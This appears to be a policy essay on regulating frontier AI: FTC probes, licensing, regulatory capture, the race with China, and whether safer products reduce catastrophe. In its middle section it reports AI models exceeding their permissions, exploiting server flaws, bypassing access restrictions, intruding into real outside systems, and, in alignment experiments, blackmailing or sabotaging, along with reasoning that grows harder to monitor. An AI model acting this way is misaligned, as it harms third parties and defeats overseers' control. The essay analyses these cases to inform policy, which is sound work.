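The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that other AI companies had received similar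 demands, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair. A company that says its test environments are secure when they aren't may be deceiving customers. As with the state laws, the risk is that a company can protect itself by saying less. The rule against unfair practices goes further, since it covers conduct that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. But the FTC has to show that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and that the benefits don't outweigh it, which would be hard for a rare catastrophe that hasn't happened.

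The FTC also can't require a company to get its approval before releasing a model. Its investigation may make developers more careful about incidents like those of 2026, but it gives them no reason to collect evidence about dangers no one has noticed yet.

### How could a regulator decide without an agreed test?

No set of tests can yet show that a frontier model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. Without those methods, a licensing regulator might block nearly everything, or approve models on weak evidence and give the public false confidence.

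The best reply is that a licence would create demand for the missing tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes this argument for licensed private auditors. The best independent testing now comes from a few small organisations that depend on the access developers choose to give them. A law requiring developers to hire auditors would draw money and talent into the field. This is plausible, but officials would have to make sure, as they would in a regulatory market, that developers didn't simply buy the easiest test.

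A regulator could also start with the dangers it can measure, such as how much a model helps with biological weapons, and make a licence depend on the results. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that the government publish hazard levels for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control within six months. That deadline seems feasible for weapons but very optimistic for loss of control. Until better tests exist, a licence could require precautions against loss of control, such as secure containment, without certifying that the model is safe.

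Emergency powers have a similar problem. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that recent proposals in California and Congress assume that somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe. Officials would need to know in advance what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it and whether it would work. On the last point, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a separate bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. This is a sensible minimum, but it wouldn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

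### Could companies or politicians misuse the power?

Economists call a regulator captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to control. Licensing would make capture more tempting, because a faster decision would be worth $50 million a month to the hypothetical developer. A large company might also lobby for requirements that it could meet easily but a new competitor could not. Officials, like private auditors, might be lenient with companies they hoped to work for later.

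Regulators can limit this by assigning examiners, rotating them between companies and publishing the reasons for each decision. The FRONTIER Act's confidentiality would make it harder to publish those reasons. Congress could protect technical details that might help an attacker while still requiring a public summary.

Political misuse is a realistic fear and harder to prevent. The Hill reported that, earlier in 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Pentagon over the safety guardrails on its models. He could stop the government's purchases but not Anthropic's other sales. With a broad licensing power, an administration might have held back the company's next model, perhaps because it thought the company was too cautious. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be a political appointee, chosen by the Secretary of Commerce.

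Anthropic's demand for a court hearing and a very high standard of proof looks more reasonable in this light. But a standard strict enough to stop every misuse would also stop many justified decisions. Congress could instead let officials pause a model for two weeks on specific written grounds, and require them to persuade a court before extending the pause. A malicious two-week pause would cost the hypothetical developer about $25 million, which is serious but bearable. The pause would also give officials time to test a model that might be dangerous.

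### Would the work move abroad, or China catch up?

A company couldn't avoid needing a licence to sell models in the United States by moving its headquarters, unless it gave up its American customers. American developers likewise can't avoid the EU's rules by staying in California. Rules on training and internal use are easier to avoid, because a company could do that work in another country and sell only the finished, approved product at home. To prevent this, Congress could make the licence depend on how the company developed the model, wherever it did so. The need to find data centres abroad and persuade researchers to follow also weakens a developer's threat to move.

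How much regulation would shrink the American lead over China depends on the kind of rule. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and a licence delays every release by three months. If Chinese progress is unaffected, the American lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because every model is delayed by the same three months. The lead in what developers have built internally doesn't shrink.

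A limit on the growth of capabilities would shrink the American lead further each year. If it halved the pace of American progress while China's pace stayed the same, the eight-month lead would disappear in 16 months. This is a strong objection to a long-lasting limit that applies only in the United States.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic limit would also slow China. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs, and may also steal models or methods. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy. If Chinese developers then lost half a month for every month the Americans lost, the lead in the example would last 32 months instead of 16.

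Nobody knows how large the effect is. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The effect would probably weaken as Chinese companies caught up, because they would have less to learn from American models.

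Lifland and colleagues see domestic rules as a first step towards an international agreement, and offer their proposals tentatively. An American limit could give negotiators a year or two to work on one. But it could also reduce China's incentive to agree, if Chinese leaders expected to take the lead by waiting. Congress could keep some bargaining power by letting the limit expire unless other countries adopted something similar. Licensing would be useful even without an agreement, because it can keep a dangerous American model off the market. But it couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equally dangerous model's weights for anyone to download.

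## Does a safer AI product make catastrophe less likely?

Customers want an AI agent that does only what they ask, and such an agent is also less likely to escape from a laboratory. Where the same work brings both benefits, a law that improves products also lowers catastrophic risk, and customers pay part of the cost.

### Where the same work serves both aims

Anthropic's reports on unauthorized actions by its models in 2026 give this idea some support. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes fairly minor cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around a restriction that required a token or a fee to access data. A travel agency wouldn't want its booking agent to do any of these things, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to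 stop them.

More serious incidents seem to have had related causes. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. An agent with the second fault might delete a customer's backups to finish a job on time. Training that removed this fault would improve the product and also make a far more capable model less likely to do something disastrous for the sake of a task.

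Security and monitoring that protect customers can also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A provider that protects a bank's data from thieves has learned much of what it needs to protect its model's weights. Tools that detect an agent misusing a customer's account may also detect one attacking the developer.

The two aims can still conflict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that safety is an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent, and that some designs may improve both. But it also says that safer designs can reduce performance. For example, a developer can more easily monitor a model that reasons in words people can read, but a model that reasons in some other form might give better answers. The paper recommends improving the safe design until choosing it means giving up little performance.

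That conflict may already have begun. According to Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who gets the right answer has little reason to mind, but the developer loses a way of noticing that a model is planning something harmful.

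### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet, least of all on catastrophes that have never happened. Safer products therefore prevent catastrophes only if good behaviour in familiar situations carries over to unfamiliar ones, which researchers call generalisation. They call the effort to make models act as people intend "alignment".

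The most encouraging experiments are by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma, where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They gave copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and measured how often each one misbehaved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

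| Extra training | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

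The last row is the best evidence of generalisation. In that training, the model only advised a person who faced a dilemma, but in the tests it had to act itself. It still did as well as a model whose training text closely resembled the tests and was 28 times as long. It also had the best overall score on a broader check of its behaviour.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

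Training models on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered their rate of misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 this way. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A law that capped the rate of misbehaviour on a published test could easily lead companies to make more models like Sonnet 4.5.

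Other research suggests that success depends on the details of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before showing them examples. Two models shown identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well with one trained on the same number about systems that behaved badly and one trained on neither. The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to those documents. But their average scores did not differ significantly on realistic agent tests, such as whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task. The researchers deliberately left out the safety training that a commercial model would receive,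 and their documents described scenarios rather than a model's own principles. The result therefore doesn't refute Kutasov and colleagues, but it shows that stories about good AI are not enough by themselves.

Lindsey is more pessimistic about alignment training's overall record, saying that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for the methods that generalise best, and they found that the obvious method did badly.

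Some evidence from outside Anthropic comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Kutasov and colleagues said in May that Anthropic had used their training methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so presumably it used them on Mythos 5 too. The model might have behaved even worse without that training, but about one run in five is still far too many for a model that could do catastrophic damage.

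In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about the future. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### Dangers that product tests miss

Some improvements to a product don't reach the models a developer uses internally. Training changes the model itself, so it has an effect wherever the model is used, but filters that block dangerous requests are separate programs, and developers often switch them off for experiments. OpenAI had switched them off before its models attacked Hugging Face, and both Anthropic and the UK institute ran their tests without the cyber safeguards that protect the public.

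Secure containment is also separate from the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Testing Claude as a product would not have found that mistake.

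Dangerous behaviour can also be too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, or roughly one case per 47,000 records. If every run had the same risk, a tester doing 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing a case. The search missed the fourth case because Anthropic hadn't realised that some other tests also had internet access.

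Anthropic then searched 481 million records of many kinds of work and found no further cases of similar severity, which lowers the rate to about one in 120 million. In the UK institute's test, however, the rate of unsanctioned actions was one in five. The tests and the actions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an average over ordinary work is a poor guide to what a model will do with hacking tools and an internet connection. Regulators would learn more from a few hundred tests in the most dangerous settings than from millions of customer conversations.

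A product can also become more dangerous because it works better. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of accuracy, gives surveillance as an example. A system that makes fewer mistakes in recognising people also makes surveillance more effective. Similarly, a model that writes code with fewer errors is more useful to criminals as well as to software companies.

### Developers the law doesn't reach

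Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. A law halves the risk at four of them but does not apply to the other two, perhaps because they are abroad or fall below its thresholds. The expected number of catastrophes a year falls from 0.06 to 0.04. If the law halved the risk at all six, the number would fall to 0.03.

The benefit would disappear if the two unregulated developers doubled their own risk in response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some idea of when they might. In the experiment, people raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move.

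These results suggest that a law that slowed the leading companies would leave unregulated rivals less far behind, and so less tempted to cut corners. But regulated companies that fell behind would be more tempted, so the law would have to restrain them firmly. However, the players were not running AI companies, which have employees, investors and reputations to consider.

Published safety methods can help in places the law doesn't reach. A foreign developer can copy the training that Kutasov and colleagues describe, and has a commercial reason to do so if customers like the result. It has much less reason to copy expensive containment for models it never sells.

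### When safer products lead to more use

Suppose customers give a model 1 billion tasks a year, and each task has a 1 in 100 billion chance of setting off a catastrophe. The risk is then about 1% a year. An improvement halves the risk of each task, and use triples to 3 billion tasks. The yearly risk becomes

3 billion × (1 / 200 billion) = 1.5%.

The total risk has risen by half even though every task is safer. Whether the improvement caused this increase depends on how much use would have grown without it. If use would have tripled anyway, the risk would have reached 3% without the improvement, so the improvement halved it. The improvement raised the risk only if use would otherwise have stayed below 1.5 billion tasks.

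Safety alone probably doesn't often double AI use, because lower prices and better performance also attract customers. Wider use also has benefits. The calculation applies only to dangers that grow with use, such as criminals misusing a model, and not to others, such as a model escaping during an internal experiment.

People may also use a safer product less carefully. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one payment in 100, and a clerk who checks every payment catches 95% of the mistakes. Five bad payments in every 10,000 get through. A new version makes a mistake in only one payment in 1,000, so the firm stops checking, and ten in every 10,000 get through. A developer could make the same error by reducing human oversight of its internal agents as they become safer, with far worse consequences.

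This tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer is called risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that it may already have affected AI companies. Training models on human feedback made them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what those companies would have released without that training.

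### Why better safety technology can make a race riskier

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how competition adds to risk compensation. The app lets users explore a race in which more powerful AI is more dangerous (see also Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*). A safety breakthrough makes AI of a given power safer. A company can keep the added safety, but competition pushes it to build something more powerful and return to the old level of risk.

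*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model in which a safety improvement can make the whole race more dangerous. Two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Its knowledge may improve while it waits. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it with no risk of disaster.

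A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −*e* if its rival wins, where *e* is again enmity. In one of the paper's examples, *e* is 0.3, so losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. Each state has a 25% chance of gaining a level of knowledge in each period. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster when a state deploys it.

The table shows what happens when one state starts ahead and the most powerful version becomes safer. The totals come from solving the model with the paper's values, on the assumption that the rivals settle on the least dangerous pattern of behavior that neither would gain by abandoning.

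| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead; both deploy the weaker version if they draw level | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; both deploy the most powerful version if they draw level | About 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | About 17% |
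| 5% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | About 5% |

At a 22% risk of disaster, the most powerful version is too dangerous to gamble on, so both states wait, and the leader has a good chance of mastering the technology before anyone takes a risk. At 16%, the gamble is worth taking, and each state also has to worry that the other will take it first. Although the technology is safer, the race is about four times as likely to end in disaster. Even cutting the technology's risk to 5% leaves the overall chance of disaster slightly higher than it was at 22%.

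When enmity between rivals is higher, safety improvements start to help sooner, because the rivals already take large risks and have less caution to give up. Modeling Cooperation similarly finds that safety research is most useful when companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can. Small improvements are most likely to make catastrophe more likely when companies are fairly careful.

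*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar pattern. Two companies choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to agree on a slower pace.

These models probably exaggerate the danger of safety research. States in the model by Stafford and colleagues have only a few versions to choose from, so a small change in risk can alter their behaviour abruptly. Modeling Cooperation says the net increase in risk in its own model is "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it depends on restrictive assumptions. More likely, competition offsets part of the benefit of safety research.

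Regulation can protect the rest if it limits the remaining risk or the growth of capabilities. A law that only requires developers to adopt a safety method leaves them free to build something more dangerous with it. In the example, a rule against deploying anything with more than a 5% chance of disaster would have kept the 16% version out of use, although regulators still have no way to measure the chance of losing control of an AI.

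### Is a modest law worth passing?

Even people who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to support laws that would reduce the risk only slightly. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) argues for accepting a targeted bill when one is available. Salib defends New York's RAISE Act against critics who wanted a better law, preferably a federal one. They complained that the act's terms were vague, that the state lacked the resources to enforce it, and that there might not be enough auditors.

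Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, replies that almost any law has such faults, and that the alternative to an imperfect bill is usually a worse one or none. He adds that a single state law can't create a patchwork, and that if one did develop, Congress could still override it later.

Events have mostly supported Salib. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the state enacted the weaker SB 53 a year later. New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds instead of setting incompatible ones, and Congress had still not passed a federal law in early December 2026. But the law New York adopted was weaker than the bill Salib defended, with maximum fines a tenth as large, so accepting a bill as proposed doesn't guarantee that it will pass in that form.

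Some people want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until someone can prove it safe. They tend to expect little direct protection from a law like SB 53 and value it mainly because it could lead to a stronger one. Incident reports and whistleblowers could reveal a frightening event early enough for governments to act, and officials would learn who is building the most powerful models. Campaigning for a modest law takes time away from campaigning for a strict one, but a public statement of support sacrifices almost nothing when the two bills aren't competing.

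The attack on Hugging Face partly tested this hope. Politicians demanded stronger rules afterwards, but they learned of the attack from the companies' public announcements, not from a report under SB 53. The history of car emissions is also inconclusive. Congress passed a weak law in 1965 and a strict one in 1970, but it might have passed the strict one even without the weak one.

The opposite fear is that a weak law will take the place of a strong one. Politicians may feel they have dealt with the problem, and companies can point to the existing rules when anyone proposes more. The danger is clearest when the weak law overrides other laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged Anthropic's draft federal bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

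A rough calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose a modest law cuts catastrophic risk by 5%, a strict law cuts it by 50%, and the strict law has a 20% chance of passing if the modest one doesn't pass. Without the modest law, the expected cut is 10%. With it, the cut is a certain 5%, plus another 45 percentage points if the strict law later replaces it. The modest law is therefore worth passing unless it reduces the strict law's chance from 20% to below about 11%.

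Political fatigue alone seems unlikely to have such a large effect, but a federal law that banned stricter state rules for many years might. If so, Salib is right about most modest laws, and Mowshowitz is right to treat those that override state law as a separate case.

Better evidence could change this judgment. Salib's case would be stronger if developers were shown to have added precautions because of SB 53, and weaker if states that rejected a modest bill soon passed a better one. California's first incident totals are due from January 2027. If legislators use them to justify stricter rules, that would support the view that modest laws are a first step. The fear that modest laws replace stricter ones would look much more justified if legislators instead cited SB 53 as a reason to reject stricter rules, or if public support for stricter rules fell wherever a modest law passed.

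### Which duties aim at catastrophe?

A useful way to sort legal duties is to ask whether each would still apply to a model that had no customers.

| Duty | Example | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Contain and monitor models during training and testing | OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 | Catastrophe |
| Protect model weights from thieves | EU Code of Practice | Catastrophe |
| Test for help with weapons and for loss of control | EU Code of Practice | Catastrophe, if the tests cover internal models |
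| Report a loss of control or theft of weights even if nobody is hurt | FRONTIER Act | Catastrophe |
| Check that AI used in hiring or credit decisions is accurate | EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Products |
| Label deepfakes | EU AI Act | Products |
| Pay for injuries from defective software | EU Product Liability Directive | Products |

Audits and safety frameworks can help make products safer or help avert catastrophe, depending on what they cover. An auditor who examines only the released version of a model, with its filters on, is checking a product. Auditors can also check for some of the causes of a catastrophe if they can inspect the developer's test environments and internal agents.

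Rules for AI products can still be worthwhile. For example, protecting job applicants is reason enough to require hiring software to be accurate. But accurate hiring software does very little to prevent a catastrophe, so a government that has adopted only rules of this kind still has to do most of the work of preventing one.
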